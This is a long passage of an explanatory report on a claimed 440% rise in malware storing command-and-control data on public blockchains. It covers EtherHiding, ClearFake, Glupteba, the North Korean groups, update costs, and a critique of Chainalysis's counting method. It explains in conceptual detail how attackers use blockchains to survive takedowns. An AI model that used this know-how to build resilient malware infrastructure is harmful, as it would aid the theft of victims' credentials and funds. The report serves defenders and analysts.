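# The reported 440% rise in blockchain-assisted cyberattacks in 2026 and the role of AI

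## What was reported in September 2026, and what does a reader need to know first?

In a blockchain-assisted cyberattack, malicious software collects its instructions, or some of its code, from a public blockchain, the type of shared ledger on which Bitcoin and Ethereum run. Chainalysis published a report on these attacks, *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops*, on 17 September 2026. The company sells software and data for tracing cryptocurrency to customers including police forces, exchanges and banks.

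Chainalysis says attackers are writing malware data to public blockchains 440% more often than they did before the middle of 2025. It says groups working for states, chiefly North Korea and Iran, now account for most of this activity. It also says the increase followed the release of powerful Chinese AI models, which it describes as having no restrictions on generating malicious code.

### The news coverage

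On 18 September, Claims Journal, a trade publication for insurers, ran a Bloomberg story by Matt Haldane, *AI Fuels 440% Surge in Hackers Using Blockchains to Aid Attacks* (2026). Haldane had also emailed questions to Eric Jardine, the head of research at Chainalysis, and quoted an outside security specialist. On 20 September the South Korean site Wikitree ran a summary by Chae Dong-su (채), *체이널리시스, 북한·이란 악성코드 블록체인에 숨긴 “데드드롭” 440% 급증 경고* (2026). TechRadar followed on 21 September with Udinmwen's *AI is helping hackers hide malware instructions on blockchains* (2026), and Tom's Hardware on 29 September with Uko's *Blockchain-assisted cyberattacks surge fivefold, driven by Iranian and North Korean state actors* (2026).

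Headlines described AI's role differently. A longer headline on Udinmwen's article presented unrestricted AI models as the cause of the 440% rise in attacks, while the headline on Uko's article described them only as "linked to an increase". Chainalysis wrote in its own summary that the attacks had surged "since the launch" of the models, which describes timing. According to 채, the company also cautioned that its measurements cannot single out one model or show that AI alone produced the rise.

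All of these articles rely on Chainalysis's own count, so they don't independently confirm the 440% figure. Chainalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells blockchain intelligence, which it argues can help detect attackers' activity on blockchains that conventional security tools can miss. That interest is a good reason to examine its counting method closely, but not to dismiss the figure.

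### Malware and command and control

Malware is software that an attacker plants on someone else's computer or network to steal information, passwords or money. The payload is the malicious code or data that the attack delivers to the infected machine. Most malware needs to communicate with the attacker, either to send back what it has stolen or to receive new orders or a newer version of the program. Security specialists call the servers and channels that carry this traffic command and control, or C2.

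C2 is also the part of an operation that attackers lose most easily. Raghuprasad (2026) explains why in *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains*, an article for Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. Traditionally, the malware carries a fixed address in its code. This may be an IP address, which is a number that identifies a machine on the internet, or a domain name like those websites use. Once a researcher has found the address, the company that hosts the server can discard all traffic to it, the registrar that manages the domain name can suspend the name, and police can obtain a court order and seize the equipment. Removing or seizing a server, domain or account in this way is called a takedown. Security companies can also add the address to blocklists, so that their customers' networks refuse the connection.

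Researchers sometimes redirect the malware's traffic to their own server, a method called sinkholing. The infected machines then connect to that server, so the researchers can work out how many victims there are and warn the affected organizations. Either way, as Raghuprasad points out, defenders need to identify only one link. The attacker then loses contact with every machine that relies on it at once.

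Attackers have been trying for decades to remove this weak point, and Raghuprasad describes several of their attempts. With a domain generation algorithm, the malware computes hundreds or thousands of random-looking domain names on a schedule and tries them until it reaches one the attacker has registered, so blocking a single name achieves little. Defenders responded by reverse-engineering the algorithms to predict the names. In domain fronting, the malware opened an encrypted connection that seemed to lead to a reputable website, while a hidden part of the request named the attacker's server. Large cloud companies have mostly stopped this by requiring the two names to match. Peer-to-peer designs remove the central server and have infected machines pass orders to one another.

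Attackers can also publish their server's current address somewhere innocent-looking, such as a social media profile, and have the malware read it there. Specialists call this a dead drop resolver. If the attackers lose the server, they can edit the profile to point every infected machine to a new one. But the company that hosts the profile can delete it.

### Public blockchains and the "dead drop"

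No company has that power on a public blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers around the world hold in matching copies. Anyone can read it or pay a fee to add to it. Entries are hard to erase because the other computers would reject an altered copy.

Each addition to the ledger is a transaction. A transaction usually records a payment from one account to another, but it can also carry a small amount of other data. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It can hold data, which its owner may be able to update by sending another transaction. An update changes what the contract returns to anyone who reads it, but the earlier transactions remain in the ledger.

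Chainalysis reports that attackers store server addresses, links to malware or commands in both blockchain transactions and smart contracts, and design their malware to read them. It calls this technique a "blockchain dead drop", whether the stored data is a payload or instructions.

The term "dead drop" comes from espionage, where it means a place where one person leaves information or an object for another to collect later, so that the two never have to meet. Here the attacker leaves data on the blockchain and the infected machine picks it up, with no direct connection between them at that step. Unlike a spy's hiding place, which is useful only while outsiders don't know about it, a blockchain entry is public from the start. Investigators who learn which account or contract to watch can read every update the attacker has posted there, and the attacker cannot withdraw any of them.

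The technique is more commonly known by an older name, EtherHiding. *New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google's threat intelligence group and its security business Mandiant, uses the term for obscuring malicious code or data by placing it on a public blockchain. The study's example is the BNB Smart Chain, which runs smart contracts much as Ethereum does. Researchers first applied the term to malicious code in smart contracts, and its use has since widened.

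The practice both names describe predates the AI models of 2025. It has been traced to 2013, when the operators of Necurs, a large network of infected computers, stored C2 domains on an early blockchain called Namecoin.

### Ordinary infections, intact blockchains

No one hacked a blockchain in these attacks, though the phrase "blockchain-assisted cyberattack" can suggest it. According to 채's account, Chainalysis said explicitly that the cryptography of Bitcoin, Ethereum, BNB Chain and Tron is unbroken, and that the attackers are misusing the public, permanent storage these networks were designed to provide. A criminal who places coded messages in a newspaper's classified pages misuses the newspaper in a similar way.

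Bloomberg's story, as carried by Claims Journal, also cites a separate figure for thefts from the cryptocurrency industry. TRM Labs, another blockchain intelligence firm, counted 207 crypto hacks in the first half of 2026, a rise of roughly 150%. The Chainalysis figure counts malware data that attackers wrote to blockchains, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

Jardine told Bloomberg, in the story that Claims Journal carried, that blockchains typically play no part in the infection itself. Attackers often get in by conventional means, such as malicious downloads or supply-chain attacks, in which they tamper with software or services that their victims already trust. The group that Magee and colleagues had tracked since late 2023, which Google labels UNC5142, was after money. It used hacked websites built with WordPress, a widely used publishing system, to distribute programs that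 steal information, and it used EtherHiding to hide malicious code or data.

The harm also takes place away from the blockchain. According to 채, once the malware has the information it needs, the attacker steals passwords and cryptocurrency account details or takes remote control of the machine.

### Longer campaigns

According to Chainalysis, the danger lies in "greater campaign durability" rather than greater destructive power. A program that reads its orders from a blockchain steals the same passwords as one that gets them from an ordinary server, but its campaign is more likely to survive a takedown.

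Suppose a programmer installs a software package with malware hidden inside it. The malware reads a server address from a blockchain and starts sending passwords to that server. A month later, the hosting company shuts the server down. If the malware had carried a fixed address, the attacker would have lost contact with the machine. Because the malware uses a blockchain dead drop, the attacker can rent another server and post its address in one new transaction. The infected machine reads the new address and reconnects, so the attacker does not have to infect anyone again.

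Chainalysis says a campaign can survive disruptions this way, including domain seizures, hosting takedowns and the removal of repositories (online stores of code from which programmers download software). Such measures still work against the server, domain or repository they target, and each presumably delays the attacker and costs them some money, but they are much less likely to end the campaign.

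Chainalysis describes public blockchains as databases that "cannot be taken offline", which is a fair description of a large ledger with copies all over the world. But an attack campaign that uses a blockchain also depends on things defenders can act on. The malware always has to remain on the victim's machine and be able to read the blockchain, and where the ledger holds only an address, the attacker also needs a working server at that address.

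It is also unclear how much damage the added durability has done. Jardine said in the Bloomberg story printed by Claims Journal that the company had not tracked how many attacks succeeded or how much money victims lost. The report is therefore evidence that attackers are using a more durable channel more often, but it does not measure whether harm has risen.

### Open-weight models

The AI part of the story depends on who controls a model after its release. A model's weights, or parameters, are the many numbers its developer adjusts during training to shape its behavior. Companies such as OpenAI and Google run their leading models on computers they control and let customers send requests. If they detect abuse, they can block the customer's access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Chainalysis and most news reports call these models "open-source", though that term can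 also imply that the developer has published the training code and data.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately, where the model's developer cannot see their requests or cut them off. They can also modify the model, and Claims Journal notes that hackers may do this to remove safeguards against cybercrime. Vitaly Kamluk, founder of the cybersecurity consultancy TitanHex, said in the same story that this gives malicious developers "greater control over the model and more privacy".

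Open-weight models and blockchain dead drops both appeal to attackers because they reduce dependence on companies that can withdraw a service. An attacker who runs an open-weight model has no account for an AI provider to close, and hosting companies can't delete instructions stored on a blockchain. The attacker will usually still need a server to receive the stolen data.

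## How do attackers store and read instructions on a blockchain?

Malware that uses a blockchain dead drop carries a reference to a fixed place on the ledger, such as an account or a smart contract, instead of the server address that older malware would carry. Randall, Hardaker and colleagues call this kind of step between the malware and the server a "naming layer" in *The Challenges of Blockchain-Based Naming Systems for Malware Defenders*. Attackers have built this step in several ways since 2013, on about ten blockchains.

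### Domain names on Namecoin

Namecoin is a cryptocurrency based on Bitcoin's code that people use to register website names ending in .bit. It has no registrar that could suspend a name. The user writes the name and its IP address into the ledger, and only someone with the user's cryptographic key can change the entry. An attacker who loses a server can therefore enter a new IP address under the old name.

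The Necurs malware contained names of this type. CoinDesk's *Trend Micro Report Finds Criminals Unlikely to Abuse Namecoin* says that researchers at the security company Trend Micro analysed a sample that repeatedly contacted four .bit domains. *How the Rise of Cryptocurrencies Is Shaping the Cyber Crime Landscape* (Eitzman, Goody and Valdez, 2018) later listed 11 malware families that used Namecoin domains, including Necurs and the GandCrab ransomware, contrary to the forecast in CoinDesk's headline.

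Reading a .bit name was harder than writing one because the internet's standard directory, the domain name system (DNS), does not include .bit. Malware could have looked names up in its own copy of the Namecoin ledger, but the whole ledger would have taken up too much space and bandwidth on an infected machine. Eitzman and colleagues found that many attackers instead gave their malware a list of servers belonging to OpenNIC, an alternative directory that did recognize the names.

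Namecoin also had very few legitimate users. Randall and colleagues cite a count that found meaningful web content on only 28 of its 120,000 registered domains four years after its launch. A company could therefore block every .bit name with little effect on its employees.

### Notes in Bitcoin transactions

Bitcoin has far more legitimate users, and attackers found ways to pass addresses through it. The operators of the Cerber ransomware did so without attaching any data. Cerber watched for payments from particular Bitcoin accounts, took the first six characters of the recipient's address and added ".top" to make a domain name, according to Industrial Cyber's *Nozomi researchers track malicious Glupteba trojan activity through blockchain technology*.

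The Glupteba botnet, a network of infected machines under one operator's control, used a simpler method in 2019. Bitcoin lets a sender attach a short piece of data to a transaction in a field called OP_RETURN. Glupteba's operators put an encrypted C2 domain in that field, The Next Web (2019) reported, citing Trend Micro's research. Each infected machine carried a fixed identifier for the operators' transactions. To find those transactions, the machine went through a public list of servers that support Electrum, a Bitcoin wallet program. It then decrypted the domain.

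Glupteba's operators could not edit an old transaction, so they changed servers by sending a new one. SC Magazine's *Glupteba malware exploits bitcoin transactions to keep C2 servers updated* quotes Trend Micro as saying that operators who lose a server "simply need to add a new Bitcoin script" for the infected machines to reconnect. The security company Sophos found that Glupteba also used the field to update its list of servers for downloading more payloads. A suspected Iranian group has since hidden routing data in Bitcoin transactions too, according to 채.

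### ClearFake, from hacked website to infected computer

An OP_RETURN field has room for a domain name but not for much code, whereas a smart contract can hold a whole script that its owner can replace. The first known campaign to use smart contracts this way was ClearFake, which Google attributes to UNC5142, a group that spreads password-stealing programs through hacked WordPress sites.

ClearFake's operators first put a small script on each hacked site that fetched the rest of the attack from Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's network. *EtherHiding*, an October 2023 report by the security company Guardio, reports that after Cloudflare blocked their accounts, the operators created a contract on the BNB Smart Chain on 9 September 2023. They first stored the word "test" in it, and every later entry was malicious code.

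The operators first broke into a website through vulnerable plug-ins, an outdated version of WordPress or stolen passwords, then added their script to the site's main template so that it would run on every page. By June 2025, Magee and colleagues had identified about 14,000 web pages containing injected code of the type UNC5142 used.

When someone visited one of these pages, their browser ran the injected script, known as a loader, along with the site's own code. The short loader contained the contract's address, the name of the function to call, and the address of an RPC provider. An RPC provider is a company whose servers pass requests to a blockchain, so users do not have to run their own node (one of the computers that hold the ledger).

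The loader sent the provider a read-only query. The provider's server looked up the contract in its copy of the ledger and returned the stored text. The visitor's browser then decoded the text and ran it as a program. In the 2023 version, this program fetched another script from a domain the attackers controlled. That script covered the page with a notice that the browser needed an update, designed to match the visitor's browser and language.

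A visitor who accepted the "update" downloaded an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other valuable data. Guardio reports seeing RedLine, Amadey and Lumma, among others. The visitor's machine queried the blockchain before the download, when it was not yet infected, whereas Glupteba machines were already infected when they did so. Eric Jardine told Bloomberg that blockchains typically play no part in the infection itself, which fits Glupteba better than ClearFake.

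Security companies kept finding and blocking the domain that served the fake notice. The attackers changed it almost daily, and Guardio counted at least 30 domains. Each change took one update to the contract, and the attackers never had to go back to the hacked websites.

### How attackers update a permanent contract

Magee and colleagues explain that a contract's program code cannot change once its creator publishes it. The data the contract holds can change, but only if the code includes a function for changing it.

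Trend Micro's *Smart Contracts for C&C* describes a simple example from a ClearFake attack that the company analysed in May 2026. One function let only the wallet that owned the contract replace the stored text, another returned the text to anyone who requested it, and the contract did little else.

UNC5142 switched from one contract to three in November 2024. The loader on each hacked website pointed to the first contract, which supplied the location of the second. The second held code that identified the visitor's operating system and tracked their progress. The third held the settings that changed most often, such as the web address of the fake notice and the key to decrypt it. Legitimate developers split up contracts in a similar way so that they can fix bugs. The split let UNC5142 redirect visitors from thousands of web pages with a single transaction to the third contract.

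Later versions of the fake notice imitated an error message or an "I'm not a robot" check and included instructions to paste a command into the visitor's computer and run it, a trick known as ClickFix. The attackers usually hosted the notice on Cloudflare Pages, an ordinary web hosting service. Cloudflare could remove a page, but the attackers could quickly create another and update the contract.

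Magee and colleagues saw no update to UNC5142's contracts after 23 July 2025, but ClearFake attacks continued. In the 2026 case, an employee of a Trend Micro customer visited a Swiss leisure website, and two infostealers were installed on the employee's computer. This time, a contract held the entire fake notice, with separate versions for Windows and Mac. Before showing the notice, the code checked for the automated browsers that researchers use. If it found one, it stopped and wrote "stop watching us :)" in the browser's log.

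Svajcer (2026), in *ClearFake WebDAV infection chain delivers Amatera stealer, ZigCryptoStealer, and NetSupport Manager*, reconstructed another attack that used code stored on the BNB Smart Chain. The attackers also used a Cloudflare Worker, in this case to insert the loader into a compromised site. It is unclear whether UNC5142 carried out either of these later attacks.

Other criminals adapted smart contracts to control machines they had already infected. APNIC's *Smargaft harnesses EtherHiding for stealthy C2 hosting* (2024) describes a botnet that mainly floods websites with traffic to knock them offline. Smargaft's operators stored the address of their command-and-control (C2) server in a smart contract, which the researchers had never seen a botnet do. Unit 42, the threat research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the operators of a later botnet, Aeternum, write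 commands, rather than a server address, into smart contracts, and that infected devices repeatedly check the contracts for new commands.

### Data in ordinary transactions, and pointers between chains

On Ethereum and similar blockchains, attackers can store a long payload without a contract by attaching it to an ordinary transaction. Glupteba's operators attached data to Bitcoin transactions in much the same way, but these transactions have room for a whole program. Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson (2025), in *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding*, found the North Korean group UNC5342 using this method on Ethereum. Its malware looked through transactions that the attackers had sent to a "burn" address, which people use to put cryptocurrency permanently out of reach. The recipient didn't matter because the malware read only the attached data.

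Stannard (2025), in *Cross-Chain TxDataHiding Crypto Heist*, argues that this method is not EtherHiding because no contract holds the payload. Google uses the name for both methods, so Stannard's definition would give a lower count of EtherHiding cases.

Data attached to a transaction is less convenient to update than data in a contract. Each transaction has an identifier, like a serial number, and malware that carries one identifier will always get the same data. To get around this, attackers can have the malware read an account's latest transaction, or they can store the identifier somewhere they can change it.

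Stannard describes malware that combined the two. He and his colleagues at Ransom-ISAC, a group that shares information about ransomware, analysed it in September 2025 after a fake recruiter tried to get a job candidate to run it. The malware looked up an account on the Tron blockchain and read its latest transaction, which contained the identifier of a transaction on the BNB Smart Chain. It then fetched that transaction and decrypted the payload inside. If the Tron query failed, it tried the Aptos blockchain. The attackers could replace the payload by posting a new transaction on the BNB Smart Chain and another on Tron to point to it.

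Stannard calls this design "takedown-proof" and suggests that attackers could extend the trail across any number of blockchains. The Aptos route protected the malware against a failure on Tron. But both routes led to the BNB Smart Chain, so a machine that could not read that chain would get no payload from either. Longer trails would give researchers more steps to follow, but they would also add connections that could fail.

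The list of storage places that Raghuprasad compiled for Cisco Talos includes Tron wallets and Solana memos, which are text notes attached to transactions. Netskope's *Blockchain dead drop resolvers explained* describes how malware named GlassWorm requests a list of recent transactions for the attacker's wallet, opens one and decodes a web address from its memo. As with Bitcoin, the attacker can't edit an old memo but can add a new one.

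Netskope also describes two malware families that read a C2 domain from a smart contract on the TON blockchain. The company checked one of these contracts and found a different domain from those Trend Micro had reported, which suggests that the attackers had updated the contract.

### Free reads and recorded writes

Reading from a smart contract is free because it does not change the blockchain. Every full node on Ethereum or the BNB Smart Chain has its own copy of the contract and its data, so one node can answer a query without involving the others. As Randall and colleagues explain, such a query does not create a transaction, so there is no fee and no entry in the ledger. According to Guardio, developers originally used these queries to read data or test a contract without any real effect.

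To write data, the attacker signs a transaction with their account's key and sends it to the network, where each node runs the contract's code and updates its copy of the data. The attacker pays a fee, known as gas, for this work. The transaction stays in the ledger, where anyone can inspect the sending account, the data and the time.

This asymmetry gives investigators a detailed history of the attacker's actions. Guardio could still see the "test" entry from ClearFake's first contract. Magee and colleagues saw that, on 18 February 2025, UNC5142 had set up a second group of contracts and added money to the wallet that controlled the first. Both groups of contracts started with identical code and had received money through the same intermediary wallet, so the analysts concluded that the same attackers very probably ran both. Researchers at the security company Nozomi traced payments to Glupteba's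 Bitcoin addresses and concluded that its operators had used at least five merchants and exchanges to fund them.

Attackers can clear a contract's current data, but not its history. In August 2026, the ChainDrop attack compromised hundreds of packages on npm, an online registry of JavaScript code. The malware read its C2 domain from an Ethereum contract, which the attackers had cleared by the time Netskope queried it.

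The ledger shows how often an attacker changed the instructions, but it normally doesn't show who the victims were or how many people read the contract. In Trend Micro's case, however, the attackers stored the public IP addresses of people who had fallen for the trick in a fourth contract, so that the fake notice would not appear to them again. Queries can also leave traces off the blockchain, since the RPC provider and the victim's own network can both log them.

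### What an update costs

Kojusner and colleagues at Google found that UNC5342, the North Korean group, updated one of its contracts on the BNB Smart Chain more than 20 times in the contract's first four months. Each update cost an average of $1.37, for a total of around $30. Other reports give similar or lower prices.

| Date | Blockchain and user | Cost of one update | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
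| Late 2015 | Namecoin, price in a criminal seller's advertisement | $0.0018 | Eitzman and colleagues |
| Autumn 2023 | BNB Smart Chain, ClearFake | $0.02 to $0.60 | Guardio |
| 2024–2025 | BNB Smart Chain, UNC5142 | $0.25 to $1.50 | Magee and colleagues |
| 2025 | BNB Smart Chain, UNC5342 | $1.37 on average | Kojusner and colleagues |
| October 2025 | BNB Smart Chain, fake-recruiter attack | About $0.15 | Stannard |
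| May 2026 | BNB test network, ClearFake | Nothing | Trend Micro |

The last entry is free because the attackers used a test network, a separate blockchain where developers try out software with coins that have no value. Trend Micro says no one can remove the contracts from it. But a test network is less certain to last than a main one, because its developers can retire it, as Ethereum's developers have done with several.

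UNC5142 paid for its updates from a wallet it had opened with about $66. Magee and colleagues say this was enough for several hundred updates, but that is true only near the bottom of their price range. At $1.50 each, $66 would pay for 44, which is still a lot for a group that made one or two updates a month.

Stannard compares the roughly $1 cost of setting up the Tron and BNB arrangement with $250 to $1,250 a month for conventional C2 infrastructure. This overstates the saving, because most of these attackers still have to pay for a server. Even so, the blockchain fees are probably too low to discourage anyone.

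### Compared with older ways of surviving a takedown

Randall and colleagues suggest that a malware author wants a naming layer where a single entry is hard for anyone to remove and blocking the whole system would hurt defenders. Older techniques usually offered one or the other.

Generated domain names depend on the ordinary domain name system, which no company could block without losing internet access. But defenders who predict individual names can register them before the attacker does. Randall and colleagues note that defenders have done this successfully, though it takes a lot of effort. Knowing in advance where the malware will look helps defenders much less with a smart contract, because they can't take the contract over.

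Attackers used to leave addresses in dead drops on ordinary websites, according to Netskope, including profile descriptions on the messaging service Telegram, text-sharing sites and GitHub's pages for short pieces of code. Traffic to these sites looks normal, and many organizations would be reluctant to block them, but the companies that run them can delete individual entries.

Like a blockchain, a peer-to-peer network has no central server to seize. But the attacker has to build the network out of infected machines, so it shrinks as victims clean their computers, and researchers can study it by posing as one of the machines. A blockchain runs on computers whose owners have nothing to do with the attack and who maintain the blockchain for their own reasons. Infected machines that get their instructions from a blockchain never need to contact one another.

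Namecoin met only the first of the two conditions, because its names were hard to remove but easy to block all at once. Bitcoin and Ethereum come much closer to meeting both. Randall and colleagues describe cryptocurrencies as the first strongly censorship-resistant systems, as far as they know, to attract a large community of legitimate users around the world. Blocking them would still disrupt some organizations more than others. A cryptocurrency exchange could not operate without access to blockchains, while a dental practice would probably never notice the loss.

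## What does the 440% figure count?

Chainalysis counted malicious writes, each of which is one transaction or contract update that puts malware data on a blockchain. It did not count reads, which leave no entry in the ledger. According to 채, the company found that the average rose from 2.06 malicious writes a day to 11.1. Bloomberg's story in Claims Journal rounds these averages to two and 11 "cases" a day.

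At 2.06 writes a day, the total would be about 750 a year, and at 11.1 a day, about 4,050. The increase is about 3,300 writes a year across all the campaigns that Chainalysis tracks. If each write cost $1.37, the average that Kojusner and colleagues found for one North Korean contract, attackers would pay about $4,500 a year for the whole increase.

### 440%, 420% and 5.2 times

Attackers were writing malware data to blockchains about 5.4 times as often as before (11.1 divided by 2.06). That is a rise of about 440%, because a percentage rise counts only the 4.4 added to the original one. Bloomberg's rounded averages would give 5.5 times and 450%.

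The heading of the Chainalysis report gives a slightly lower figure, a "5.2x Surge YoY" (year on year). 5.2 times as many is a rise of 420%. BlockchainReporter, a cryptocurrency news site, reported both percentages, with a 420% rise over the past year and a 440% rise since attackers began using Chinese open-weight models to produce malware.

In its own summary, Chainalysis measures the 440% rise from the launch of those models, not from attackers' first use of them, which is much harder to date.

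The two comparisons probably share much of their data, so the 420% figure does not independently confirm the 440% figure. But the figures are close, which suggests that the size of the rise doesn't depend heavily on the starting point Chainalysis chose.

### Which months Chainalysis compared

Chainalysis published its report about 14 months after the middle of 2025, yet Bloomberg and 채 both describe the rise as taking less than a year. Chainalysis probably stopped counting some time before it published. The latest figures 채 mentions are for the second quarter of 2026, which ended on 30 June. If the count ended around then, the period after mid-2025 would have lasted about a year.

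The start of the earlier period is less certain. Chainalysis mentions the share of activity linked to states in early 2024, so it has some data from that time, but neither article gives the first month included in the average of 2.06. If the average covers all of 2024, it includes months when very few groups used the technique. An average for the first half of 2025 alone might be higher, which would make the later rise smaller.

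An average also doesn't show how activity changed within each period. The later period's average of about 11 writes a day could come from a constant 11 a day, a steady climb from two a day to 20, or a quiet year with one extremely busy month. The last pattern would be much weaker evidence of a lasting change.

### Writes, attacks and victims

A malicious write is a step in running an attack campaign, so the number of writes is not the number of attacks or victims. An attacker can infect thousands of machines with a single write, or make dozens of writes and infect nobody. Chainalysis has not tracked how many attacks succeeded, so its count cannot show which happened more often.

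Google's two studies of EtherHiding show that the number of blockchain writes can be a poor guide to the number of victims. UNC5142 made one or two updates a month, yet Google found about 14,000 web pages with injected code of the type the group used. SiteGuarding's *Cybercriminals Weaponize Blockchain Technology to Hide Malware Distribution Networks* dates these discoveries to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and takes their number as a sign of indiscriminate targeting. UNC5342, the North Korean group, updated one contract about five times a month, but its targeting is much narrower, using fake job offers aimed at software developers.

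Google saw no updates to UNC5142's contracts after 23 July 2025, close to the date that divides Chainalysis's two periods. Losing one or two writes a month would hardly affect a total that now exceeds 300 a month, though it could have mattered a great deal to people visiting those 14,000 pages.

Better defense can also increase the number of writes. ClearFake's operators made almost daily writes in 2023 because security companies were blocking their domains. If the companies had blocked the domains twice as quickly, the operators would have needed about twice as many writes to keep the campaign going.

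The malware's design also affects the count. Operators who store only a server address only need to write again when the server moves, while those who store commands, as Aeternum's operators do, must write each new command. The Tron and BNB arrangement that Stannard described takes two writes to replace one payload. If more attackers adopted designs like these, writes would rise even if the number of infections stayed the same.

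Most headlines nevertheless treated the count as a number of attacks. Uko's article in Tom's Hardware had a headline about cyberattacks surging "fivefold", and the longer headline on Udinmwen's TechRadar article applied the 440% to "these attacks". The Claims Journal headline was about a surge in hackers using blockchains, which could suggest over five times as many hackers. The text of the Bloomberg story is more accurate, because it applies the percentage to instances of malware instructions in transactions and contracts. 채 likewise refers to malicious records on blockchains.

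The looser wording did not originate with the journalists. Chainalysis's own heading announces a surge in "Blockchain-Assisted Cyberattacks", although its count is of writes.

### How many attackers nine more writes a day could mean

The increase from 2.06 to 11.1 writes a day is about nine more each day. Many new attackers or a few busy ones could have produced it. Studies of individual campaigns give some idea of the range.

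| Example | Approximate pace | Number needed for nine more writes a day |
|---|---|---|
| ClearFake, autumn 2023 | One write a day | 9 campaigns |
| UNC5342's contract, studied by Kojusner and colleagues | 20 writes in 120 days | 54 contracts |
| UNC5142, 2024–2025 | One or two writes a month | 135 to 270 campaigns |

Google attributes ClearFake to UNC5142, so the fastest and slowest rates in the table may belong to the same group at different times. Even a good estimate of the number of groups would therefore be a poor guide to the number of writes. Attackers can also automate their updates, and a single program posting a new entry every two hours and 40 minutes would account for the entire increase.

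Chainalysis says it has identified at least 15 campaigns. If 15 campaigns were active at once and made 11.1 writes a day between them, each would average one write about every 32 hours. That is more than four times the pace of the North Korean contract in the table. Some of the 15 have probably ended, and if so, the rest would have to write even more often to reach the same total.

Based on these numbers, much of the rise appears to have come from frequent updates, or from campaigns that each used several contracts, rather than from dozens of separate new attackers. In one reported arrangement of this kind, a Russian-speaking criminal group rents out malware and uses one wallet to manage separate contracts for different customers or campaigns. Each new customer could add a contract and more writes without adding another operator. The conclusion would be weaker if the true number of campaigns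 were far above 15.

### The share linked to states

Chainalysis also reports that, as of the second quarter of 2026, groups linked to North Korea and Iran made up about two-thirds of the activity it newly observed each quarter. State-linked groups made up about half of all the activity it had tracked, up from a minimal share in early 2024.

The two shares can both be right because the total includes older activity, from when criminals such as ClearFake's operators were the main users. Chainalysis's statement that state groups "now represent the majority" of activity is true of new activity, but "about half" is more accurate for everything the company has tracked.

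The low share in early 2024 fits what Google saw. Kojusner and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that UNC5342 was the first state-backed group they had observed using EtherHiding, and that Google had been tracking the group's use of the technique since February 2025. State groups may have used it unnoticed before then, but there is no sign of large-scale use.

If "activity" means writes and the two-thirds share applies to the whole later period, neither of which is certain, state-linked groups would have made about 7.4 of the 11.1 writes a day and everyone else about 3.7. The earlier total was 2.06 a day, so writes by everyone else would have grown by at least 80%, and state-linked groups would account for at most about four-fifths of the increase.

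On these assumptions, criminals also used the technique more, but most of the rise came from a small number of state-backed groups. The total could change sharply if one of those groups changed its methods, so the 440% figure is a poor basis for predicting what attackers in general will do next.

The shares also depend on attribution, the judgement that a particular group or state is behind an attack. Chainalysis's chart covers only attributed writes, so it leaves out any that the company recognized as malicious but could not link to a group. Researchers focus heavily on government-backed hackers and may overlook a minor criminal, so a share calculated from attributed writes alone would probably overstate how dominant state groups are.

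### Which campaigns the count includes

Analysts usually find malicious blockchain entries by starting with malware from an infected machine or a hacked website. The malware points to an account or contract, and analysts can then go through its history. Reading through the blockchain alone isn't enough, because attackers often encode or encrypt the entries. If no researcher has examined the malware that points to a contract, the contract may be full of malicious entries that nobody has recognized.

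According to 채, Chainalysis tracks this activity on five major blockchains and across at least ten named malware families. Attackers have used about ten blockchains since 2013, so the count could exclude some campaigns that other researchers have described. The cases in 채's article involve Bitcoin, the BNB Smart Chain, Polygon, Tron and Aptos. If those are the five, the count leaves out Ethereum, Solana and TON, which attackers have also used.

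Chainalysis's incomplete coverage matters more because it may have found a larger share of the writes in the later period, when researchers paid much more attention to the technique. Google published its two studies in October 2025. In December, the blockchain analysis company Crystal Intelligence published *How we proved North Korea's blockchain malware campaign* (2025), which followed three reports by Ransom-ISAC on malware hidden in transactions. Several security companies published further studies in 2026. Each newly identified account gives analysts more writes to count, so better detection can look like growth in the activity.

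Blockchain records are permanent, which reduces this problem. Analysts who discover a contract in 2026 can also count any writes its owner made in 2024, while an ordinary server that has since gone offline might leave no comparable record. But they still have to discover the contract, and if a campaign ended in 2024 and nobody kept a copy of its malware, its writes will probably remain uncounted.

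Better detection could explain the whole rise only if Chainalysis had missed about 81% of the writes in the earlier period, even if it found every one in the later period. That seems unlikely because the technique leaves a permanent public record, although outsiders can't easily judge the company's coverage of the earlier period.

A smaller difference could still change the result considerably. If Chainalysis found 80% of the later writes but only 40% of the earlier ones, the true average would have risen from about 5.2 to about 13.9 a day, an increase of about 170%.

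The count might also understate the rise. Analysts have had less time to find recent campaigns, so they may add more writes to the later period as they find more campaigns. Similarly, *Crypto crime topped $150 billion in 2025 as state-backed actors scaled onchain* notes that Chainalysis keeps updating its historical data on cryptocurrency crime and that its estimate for 2024 rose significantly within a year.

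Thomson Reuters describes Chainalysis's $154 billion crime total for 2025 as a minimum, because blockchain forensic firms count only what they can prove from the ledger. The averages of 2.06 and 11.1 are probably minimums for the same reason. But the 440% figure compares two incomplete counts, so it is too high if Chainalysis missed a larger share in the earlier period and too low if it missed a larger share in the later one.

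The percentage is especially sensitive to missed writes because the starting number is small. Counting one more write a day in the earlier period would raise that period's average to 3.06 and reduce the increase from about 440% to about 260%. A single campaign as active as ClearFake was in 2023 could have made that many writes. Counting one more write a day in the later period would have less effect, changing the increase to about 490%.

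Chainalysis could have described the same data as an increase of nine writes a day, but a 440% surge in cyberattacks makes a stronger case for its products. Anyone with a list of the accounts and contracts, and the dates of the two periods, could repeat the count from the public ledgers.

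## What have North Korean operators done with the technique?

UNC5342, the North Korean group that paid about $1.37 for each update to its smart contract, poses as an employer to get malware onto software developers' computers. Palo Alto Networks calls this campaign "Contagious Interview". Google has tracked the group's use of EtherHiding since February 2025. The company uses "UNC", short for "uncategorized", to label a cluster of attacks that seem to be the work of the same people but that its analysts are not yet ready to assign to an established group.

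According to Kojusner and colleagues, the campaign steals cryptocurrency, which helps the North Korean government get around international sanctions, and gathers intelligence. A developer's computer is useful for both because it may hold the developer's own cryptocurrency and passwords to an employer's network.

### Fake job interviews

The attackers create recruiter profiles on LinkedIn and job boards, often under the name of a well-known technology or cryptocurrency firm. They have also invented employers, such as BlockNovas LLC and SoftGlide LLC, and given them websites and social media accounts. Once a developer shows interest, the "recruiter" often moves the conversation to Telegram or Discord.

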